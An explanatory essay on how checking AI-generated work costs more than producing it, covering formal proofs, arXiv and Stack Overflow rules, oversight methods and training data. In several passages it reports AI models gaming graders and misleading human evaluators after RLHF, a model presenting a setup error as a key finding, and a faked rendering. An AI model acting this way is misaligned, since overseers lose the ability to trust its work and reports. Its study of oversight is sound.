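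Buzzard replies on Xena that people can test for these problems by comparing the formal theorem with the paper's and compiling the code themselves. He has no reason to think that OpenAI's code will fail such tests, though many of its files had not yet gone through them in November. Comparator also catches some reward hacking, because a proof that substitutes an easier theorem or adds an extra axiom fails its comparison.

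Compiling a formal proof can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check like this takes little expert time, but few mathematicians could run it without help.

Karagila's refusal to read the Lean proof is reasonable, because Lean's kernel checks it. The formal statement is worth a set theorist's time, and a statement about what one axiom implies probably depends on more definitions than Fermat's Last Theorem does. If he or a colleague confirmed the statement and the code compiled with no extra axioms, he would have little reason to doubt the result.

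Checking the Lean code does not check the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. A model that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the model has changed the argument. The theorem is then true, but the written proof, which people will learn from, may still contain a mistake.

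### Truth, novelty and understanding

Formal verification makes it easy to check whether a theorem is true, provided that the definitions are short or already in Mathlib. It does not show whether the theorem is new, because Lean accepts a correct proof regardless of when the theorem was first proved.

Language models do help with novelty as search engines. According to Scientific American, they can easily find papers that even experts don't know, and some supposedly open Erdős problems turned out to have solutions in such papers. A mathematician can confirm an earlier proof by reading the paper the model found, but a failed search doesn't show that a result is new, since it may already exist under another name.

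Understanding a proof takes the most human time. AI fails' *Even more on AI and math* describes a theoretical computer scientist who had posed two open problems in 2015. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who doesn't work in that area, gave the first one to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and got a solution on the first try, after nearly an hour. The proof was more than seven pages long, and the computer scientist who had posed the problem struggled to keep its notation in his head or see the idea behind it. He and O'Donnell had the AI search the proof for faults, partly by trying many examples, and it found none.

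He decided that proving the result himself would be easier than working out the AI's proof. Knowing the answer in advance helped, and he proved a slightly stronger result in two pages, though it took him long enough that he fell behind on other work. His proof shows that the theorem is true, but he still can't say from his own reading whether the AI's seven-page proof is correct.

This is one case, and he admits that people usually find their own proofs easier to remember. Machine proofs aren't always hard to follow, since the AI proof for the 60-year-old Erdős problem was less than a page long. But his experience shows why he would not have been satisfied with a certificate from Lean, which would have removed any doubt about the theorem without helping him understand why it holds.

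Friedman goes further in his essay for Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know that the classification of finite simple groups is true either, since hardly anyone has read its 15,000-page proof. They have relied on the authority of other people, who missed some of the faults that Lean exposed. Friedman's standard describes understanding well, but it is too strict for anyone who only wants to use a theorem.

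### Who does the checking

Few new papers come with a formal proof, so referees still read most of them. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist in Texas, was on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), published on the Proofs and Prompts site, Kretschmer estimates that at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile (29%) were poor and relied heavily on AI. The extra submissions made up about a third of the total, so his estimate is close to what we would expect if AI accounted for all of them, although one reviewer's pile is a small sample.

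Six of the 12 papers were obviously bad and took him little time, but the others were harder to spot. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

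Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. SODA already had such a rule, but it was vague, and authors who broke it rarely faced consequences. Disclosure may also single out too many papers for referees to give each one extra attention. De Bie (2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*) looked at 152 new papers in two fields during one week in September. In 35% of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and another 56% had no statement about AI.

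A boycott is also unlikely, given these numbers. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin calls for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, but concedes that those who observe it will be at a disadvantage to those who don't. At least a third of the papers in De Bie's sample would already have violated it.

Another approach is to charge the companies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends that papers a responsible mathematician fully understands go through the usual channels. For results that nobody understands yet, it recommends that the company search the literature for related ideas, write the proofs in the normal style, formalize them as far as possible, and disclose the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also help pay for the work of understanding the results, with independent nonprofit institutions deciding who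 gets the money.

Under this scheme, much of the work of checking would fall on whoever decides to publish, which upvotes on Stack Overflow fail to achieve. But the scheme is only a recommendation. A week after the statement appeared, OpenAI released its 722 papers through its own repository, although the statement had asked for one that no AI company controls. Many of the papers had no formal proof.

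Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, would rather reward people who check proofs. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) presents a site where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, point out earlier work or confirm that a proof seems correct. The site would record each contribution. Trombetti himself has posted AI-generated solutions to group theory problems without checking every detail, which he describes as part of the experiment.

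ProofForum invites the requests for checking that MathOverflow forbids, but its readers know to expect them and can choose the problems they care about. Whether enough readers will take part depends on how much the credit helps them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that mathematicians privately value making sense of existing results but publicly reward whoever proves a theorem first. As long as hiring committees also reward being first, a record of careful checking on ProofForum may help a career little more than a Stack Overflow badge does.

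### arXiv's penalties

The server arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review, holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. In May 2026 arXiv clarified the penalty, which FlowingData (2026) reprints. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

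Such evidence includes invented references and remarks from the model to its user, such as a note to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A moderator can spot these without understanding the mathematics, so applying the rule takes much less work than refereeing. Unlike Stack Overflow's ban, the rule does not affect authors who use AI and check the result.

Like Stack Exchange's evidence standard of May 2023, arXiv's ban catches only careless people. A paper with real references and a proof that fails on page 20 would escape it. Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

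By November arXiv had also decided to cap the number of papers each person can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). Like Stack Overflow's 30-minute wait for new users, a cap limits submissions without anyone having to judge them. It gives authors a reason to submit their best work first, but it also holds back careful researchers with many good results.

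### What remains of MathOverflow's case

Timothy Chow argued in a 2025 discussion among Lean users that the origin of a mathematical argument doesn't matter once somebody has properly vetted it (Chow and Tao 2025). The person who wrote the most popular reply to the 2024 test on MathOverflow despised AI-generated content, but similarly had no objection to an answer that used an idea from AI if the person posting it understood every detail, had checked the references and wrote it in their own words.

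MathOverflow could adopt a rule allowing a machine's proof if the user also posts a Lean file that compiles and states the theorem entirely in Mathlib's terms. Readers would then have only a few lines to check. This would work for some questions in subjects that Mathlib covers well, but not where Mathlib lacks the definitions. According to Xena, a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. Most experts could read an ordinary proof faster than they could read that much code.

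Many users also want to understand why an answer is correct. The man who tested o1 thought he could have confirmed its answer about the matrix with a computer algebra program, but he found the answer that a person posted five days later much easier to understand. A rule that let users post the checked formula at once, with a label, would have given the asker a solution several days earlier. Terence Tao's proposal to allow verified numerical results would permit something close to this. But such a rule might also have made the later answer less likely, if the person who wrote it had seen that the question already had a solution.

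## What the cost gap means for overseeing AI systems

AI models now write code, run experiments and propose research for the companies that build them, and somebody has to judge this work before anyone relies on it. Oversight of an AI system means that people, or tools they trust, judge and correct what it does. The trouble at the Q&A sites suggests an argument for expecting oversight to go wrong too:

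1. Oversight needs people to judge AI work.
2. Judging the work can cost more than producing it.
3. Few people are able to judge it.
4. Overseers will therefore refuse the work, check only a sample, trust it because of its source, or go by its appearance.

On Stack Overflow, moderators refused machine-generated answers, readers trusted authors with high reputation scores, and many voters probably judged answers by how they looked.

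### How far the comparison holds

A laboratory can also have more AI output than its experts have time to check. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of how well language models choose research directions, six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 15,000 hours to read them all, or about eight years of full-time work.

The proposals also looked better than they were. Experts compared some of them with papers people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A hurried reviewer, who notices mainly the presentation, would underestimate the difference.

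Experts are scarce everywhere, but a laboratory can pay them. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 specialists and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting a task. No volunteer on Stack Overflow would do that to check one answer. Still, training new specialists takes time even when there is money for it, and specialists can't do their own research while they review AI work.

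A laboratory also knows where the work came from, so it doesn't need a detector, and a ban on AI-generated work would make it discard everything its AI systems produce. It can require evidence that Stack Overflow users don't have to supply, such as test results, raw data and a record of each step. If reviewers fall behind, it can run fewer AI agents, though competition gives it a reason not to. Because it benefits from the work, it also has more incentive to check it than a volunteer on a Q&A site, who gets almost nothing for checking. That incentive is weaker for errors that would mostly harm customers or strangers.

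The argument's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from its premises alone. A laboratory can pay for a full check of work that is valuable enough, and it can often make the work easier to check. But this helps only if reviewers usually reach the right verdict, and the way companies train models can make that less likely.

### Training on human approval

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a chatbot's outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the chatbot to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook some type of error, this training does nothing to remove it. If they like a certain style, training makes that style more common, whether or not the answers are correct.

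Votes on the Stack Exchange network have served as such ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which other researchers trained a model to score well on a reward model based on the network's upvotes. The trained model's answers became longer and worse.

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training of this kind also makes people worse at judging a model's work. They compared each of two small models before and after the training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, during which they could write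 tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of a model they were judging.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies.

| | Questions, untimed ratings | Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programming |
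|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. In the first column, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

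In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Before training, its wrong programs usually failed the first test. The code also became more tangled and had fewer separate functions. Evaluators found it harder to read, so they relied more on their tests.

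Training had made the work harder to check. Nobody designed ChatGPT's answers to get past Stack Overflow's reviewers, but the researchers rewarded these models for passing a quick check. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general. But rewarding correctness requires someone to establish which answers are correct, and the researchers could do that only because they had chosen tasks with known answers.

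The models were small and are long out of date, and a company would probably use a better reward than two easy tests. Only ten people judged the programs, but error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup.

A laboratory can examine a model's internal activity, which a website's moderators can't. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small program that uses that activity to estimate whether the model's output is flawed. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But on the model that had learned from the two easy tests, probing worked little better than guessing.

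Since then, AI graders have taken over some of the rating, and models may learn what these graders rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His complaint is one user's impression, and neither source measures people's accuracy before and after training. The two sources suggest that the problem persists, but they don't show whether current models mislead people more or less than those of 2024 did.

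### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key. Nobody can look up which of two research projects will turn out better, but a laboratory that wants AI to do research needs someone or something to choose between them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that choice in AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the scores differ by at least two points, and the researchers reported strong confidence in them. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

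The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of pairs (about 55), against an estimated 77% (about 71) for human researchers. Guessing would get 46 right on average. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of getting 55 or more right, but if ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about a third. Even the best score is therefore weak evidence of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

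Models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which probably has little to do with whether the project is worth doing.

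The human figure of 77% describes agreement among the researchers on the clearest cases, after expert discussion. Before the discussions, estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used revised scores and kept only those with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also required a large difference in score. On an ordinary proposal, a laboratory that pays one expert for an opinion may well get a different one from a second expert. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal. A second reader can correct such mistakes, but that takes more expert time.

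A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* said that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more resources. The researchers may also have been wrong, since *TASTE* counts their preferences as correct without anyone having carried out the projects.

A laboratory can test some research choices by carrying them out. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempt each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coder, and the best human attempt becomes the task's expert baseline. *TasteVal* therefore compares how well the attempts turned out, while TASTE relies only on experts' opinions.

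### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI gave AI models its employees' regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It also reports that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

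GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading the conclusions would see an interesting result, and would have to check the settings to discover that it came from a setup mistake.

Epoch published a further test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so finding this difference took grading by hand.

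A model that scores 65% doesn't save 65% of the work, because a reviewer doesn't know beforehand which parts are wrong and has to check all of them. If a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking the model's version takes six hours and repairing it takes four, the model has saved no time. The premise that judging can take more human time than producing is easily true for tasks like these, because the model's own work takes no human time.

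One task was an exception. Epoch removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The cost gap hardly matters for this task, because the charts are usually fine and people can probably tell at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable.

### AI critics

If people are too slow, another model can look for the faults. This would undermine the premise that oversight needs people, and the results are impressive in some areas. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Claude wrote the reviews and GPT-5.5 was the AI judge,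 according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The editors' verdict is the stronger evidence, since two models may share the same taste in reviews. But both verdicts were about which review was better, and a thorough, constructive review can still miss a fatal flaw in the paper. The experiment also left out decisions about what to publish, where missing such a flaw would matter most.

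Critics have been less effective on professional work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people compare each result with a paid professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the test came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Most projects still fell short in the newer runs, even though a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and the first agent then revised it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* mentions a rendering that GPT-5.5 had faked. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, so an AI judge that can't do that will accept the rendering.

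Critics also tend to share the faults of the models they check. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising AI argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

Suppose each of three AI critics misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each critic's misses are errors that none of the three can detect, all three miss about 10% of errors. A fourth critic that also can't detect those errors would barely lower that rate.

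Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more biased. Using a critic from a different company may reduce this bias, but it doesn't remove errors that models from all companies share.

Bavaresco (2025) tested models as judges on a range of language tasks and found them reliable on some, but reliability varied widely between tasks and models. Bavaresco advises validating a model against human judgements before using it to judge. People therefore still have to do some of the judging, though perhaps only enough to learn which models they can trust to judge which tasks.

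### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a person who decides. Proponents hope that people can follow an objection more easily than find one. In the 2023 example where ChatGPT misdiagnosed the beginner's C++ program, an opponent would only have had to suggest trying position 3, and the reader could have seen the mistake within seconds.

In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and others had models debate questions about passages from a collection that Wen and colleagues later used. The human judges, who couldn't read the passages, answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

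This is a large improvement, but the debaters could quote from a passage, and the software verified the quotations for the judges. A debate about which safety project will succeed has no such text to settle disputes. Debate also fails if neither model detects the flaw, and two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. Wen and colleagues add that researchers have seldom tested methods like these on subtle, misleading errors, the kind overseers most need help with.

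### Work in checkable pieces

Overseers can also choose or divide tasks so that a program can check the results. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI more "number-go-up tasks", which produce a number that anyone can verify, such as making a model more resistant to prompts that try to get around its safety rules. Even a model nobody trusts could do such work, because people can verify the number without relying on what the model tells them.

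For longer answers, experts can write the marking scheme in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this to test how well models can instruct people in scientific work. Software then scores each answer at minimal cost. If the scheme took 20 hours to write and replaced a 15-minute reading of each answer, it would save experts time after the first 80 answers. This method suits an institute that puts the same questions to many models, but not a laboratory where every task is new.

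Somebody still has to decide what to measure, as frmsaul concedes, and some questions are hard to turn into a number. frmsaul's example is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. If a company also trains a model on the measure, it could run into the same problem as Wen's experiment did with its two easy tests.

Errors can also lie in how the pieces fit together. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs that seem reasonable one at a time while the text as a whole achieves nothing. He worries most about places where a model adds an extra assumption or applies a theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover. A reviewer who checked each paragraph separately could approve them all. Formal verification avoids this in mathematics by checking how every step fits the others, but few other subjects have an equivalent.

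### Random audits

In an audit, reviewers check a small random sample of work and use it to judge the rest. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 pieces of AI work, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours, while checking 300 would take 75. If all 300 are correct, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 are wrong. Because the sample is random, a polished piece is as likely to be checked as a clumsy one.

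Nearly 100 of the other 9,700 could still be wrong, and the laboratory doesn't know which. Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the errors, as the students in Wen's programming task did after the model was trained, a clean audit of 300 shows only that fewer than about 2% are wrong.

Rare disasters are even harder to detect with audits. If one piece in 10,000 contains a catastrophic mistake, auditors would have to spend 7,500 hours checking about 30,000 pieces to have a 95% chance of finding one. Audits therefore suit work in which errors are fairly common and each does limited harm. For other work, a laboratory needs to check every piece or have a way to limit the damage.

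An audit also covers only the model and the kind of work it sampled. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Idrissi argues for continuing independent audits because a system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so a laboratory that switched to the new model would have had to start its audit again after 11 weeks.

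## What the cost gap means for training data

AI companies train their models on text from Q&A sites, so an unchecked answer can mislead readers today and introduce errors into future models. The cost gap threatens this source of data in two ways. Machine-generated answers can enter the public archive faster than people can correct them. People also take questions to private chats, so the archive gains no corrected answers to those questions.

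### Votes as a record of checking

Most text on the web doesn't show whether anybody tested what it says. A page on Stack Overflow has votes, comments and edits, and often an answer marked as accepted. Somebody has already run the code or followed the argument, and a developer who trains a model on the page benefits from that work. Stack Overflow advertises a dataset of more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators". If people spent only five minutes reading and testing each post, the dataset reflects about 2,400 years of full-time work.

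Developers can turn votes into training data by pairing answers to the same question. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early version with 5.8 million pairs. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues made about 15 million pairs from the Stack Exchange network, each with two answers that had different scores. They trained a reward model to give every answer a number, *r*. The model's estimate of the chance that answer A outscored answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)), which is 50% if the numbers are equal and 88% if A's number is higher by 2. Training adjusts the numbers to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher one.

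Wang and colleagues also compared 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the Q&A site Quora. The Stack Exchange pairs produced the best reward model on all five benchmarks. On one benchmark, that model picked the better reply 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the Reddit model and 69% for the Quora model. A model trained only on pairs from the Mathematics site did almost as well (83%), so what it learned from those votes was useful far outside mathematics.

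With more pairs, the reward models also became better at rejecting well-written replies that contained deliberate errors. This suggests that voters respond to more than fluent writing, although an earlier chatbot trained to score highly on a reward model based on upvotes gave longer and worse answers.

The code for the customer orders shows how the record can mislead. It ended with a score of −2, so a model trained on it paired with a better answer would learn to prefer the better one. But for its first few weeks the code had three upvotes and no downvotes, and a model trained on a copy of the archive from that time would learn to prefer the faulty code. The accepted mark would also stay on that code unless the asker moved it. Recent answers probably have fewer readers to notice such faults, now that the site is much quieter.

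### Selling the record

In 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to give OpenAI access to the site's posts. Many users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Some replaced their answers with protest messages. One user who did this to their highest-rated answers said moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Under the site's terms, users cannot withdraw the permission they gave the company to publish and distribute their posts.

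The reason given for this, in an email that a user posted online and ITPro could not authenticate, was that posts become "part of the collective efforts" of everyone who contributed to them. The argument has some merit, because other people may have corrected the answer, and the comments underneath make little sense without it. An author who wipes the text also destroys a record of other people's work. But if posts are a collective effort, the people who checked them also have a claim to some of the money, and the company doesn't pay them.

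Stack Overflow now licenses its data to many AI developers. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar told MLOps Community that these include OpenAI, Google, the cloud providers and "all the AI labs", and that they have to credit the sources. Developers can credit a post when a tool looks it up, but usually not when a model answers from its training.

According to Sherwood News, the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million, while its annual loss has shrunk from $84 million to $22 million. Most of the revenue comes from business products such as Stack Internal, but some comes from data licensing. For comparison, in 2024 Reddit made more than $200 million from licensing its users' posts.

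The company advertises the data as both "human-generated" and "verified", but a post can be one without being the other. The bans help support the claim that people wrote the posts, while votes and corrections support the claim that somebody checked them.

### How much machine-generated text got in

By April 2023, 18 sites in the network had announced bans. For *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers from the four months after ChatGPT's release. It flagged 3.6% of them. Before the bans, the rate was similar on sites that later banned AI and those that didn't. Afterwards, it fell sharply on the sites with bans, though not to zero, and rose slightly on the others.

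The 3.6% is an unreliable estimate of how much AI text there was, because false positives could account for all of it. Ma and colleagues counted scores above 0.90, and in the company's own tests a detector with that threshold wrongly flagged 8% of human answers. The difference between the two groups of sites is better evidence that the bans removed or deterred AI answers. False positives should affect both groups about equally, unless a ban also changes how people write.

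Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, not including Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14% more common than expected from the earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and none rose by more than about 7%.

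The rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people had edited answers least, and there was none on the most edited third. Liu found the same pattern among answers that nobody had edited, which suggests that editors weren't what kept the AI text out. The pattern also depended on how often authors revised their own answers, and edits by other people made little further difference. Authors who come back to improve their answers may have had less use for a chatbot.

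These percentages measure vocabulary, not the share of answers a model wrote, since some people may have picked up the words from reading chatbots' replies. If machine-generated text is concentrated on certain sites, as Liu suspects, a network-wide average will mislead developers who train on only some of them.

Later removals were rare. Liu compared copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers had disappeared, including 1,867 from after ChatGPT's release. A machine-generated answer that survived its first few months therefore probably stayed. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow moderators deleted suspected ChatGPT answers after a new detector flagged them, so the ban there had missed some too.

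Reddit offers a partial comparison. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments and found that machine-generated ones had not increased faster in communities where people seek information than in others. This doesn't rule out an increase across all of Reddit.

### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors could build up over several generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data.

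Suppose an archive has 1,000 answers about customer orders, and one of them warns that a customer may order twice on the same date. A model trained on the archive writes 1,000 new answers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the warning. The chance that none of them includes it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new answers has no way to recover the warning.

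If the warning survives, it faces the same risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A warning that appeared in ten of the original answers would have only about a 4% chance of disappearing within five rounds. Repeated copying therefore mostly threatens the unusual cases, which are often why people ask an expert.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the one before. Later models became worse at predicting real articles, but the decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

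In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers normally add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They trained series of small models on simple stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when the researchers kept all the earlier stories.

They also proved a similar result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one. If the data accumulate, the error after ten rounds is at most about 1.55 times the first error (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100), and it never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow. In the customer orders example, the original warning would always stay in the data, but after ten rounds it could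 be as little as one answer among 11,000.

Keeping the old data limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with pictures of faces, the model still seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

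Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". *Position* (2025) found eight definitions in the research and argued that people have exaggerated the threat. An error that rises a little and then levels off is not a collapse by Gerstgrasser's definition, but it would still disappoint a company that expected its next model to be better.

AI developers can keep training on Stack Overflow's old posts, so the results for accumulated data fit the site better than those for replaced data, and a complete collapse is unlikely. But the old posts don't cover newer subjects. A programming library released in 2026, for example, has no answers from before ChatGPT.

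The kind of synthetic text matters too. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on AI-written textbook chapters gave notably worse results. The experiments covered only one round of training, so they don't show what happens after several.

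Rephrased text keeps its human author's content. If this is also true on Q&A sites, an answer that a programmer wrote and a chatbot reworded should do much less harm as training data than one the chatbot composed, though Stack Overflow forbids both.

### Training on checked machine answers

Developers can also filter synthetic data before they train on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that models can keep improving on synthetic data if a person or a program checks the examples and selects the good ones.

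Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. In one experiment, a model started with 500 images of handwritten digits and generated new ones. A second program, the verifier, kept the 10% it rated most realistic for the next round of training. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the model's images deteriorated badly.

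Over many rounds, however, the model learns the verifier's errors. Suppose the right value is 10, but the verifier gives its highest score to 11. A model starts at 9.4, and each round of training halves its distance from 11. It moves to 10.2, then 10.6, then 10.8. Its error drops from 0.6 to 0.2 in the first round, but then rises to 0.6 and 0.8. A developer who stopped measuring after one round would think the method worked.

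*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes this as relocating collapse towards the verifier's errors. On a Q&A site, the verifiers are voters. If few voters have customers who order twice in a day, popular answers will often ignore that case, and models trained on those answers may ignore it too.

The choice of check also matters. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly retrained four small models on code the models had written. They kept all the code in some runs, filtered it with fixed rules in others, such as requiring that it compile, and had the model score its own code in others. After five rounds, every model was worse than at the start.

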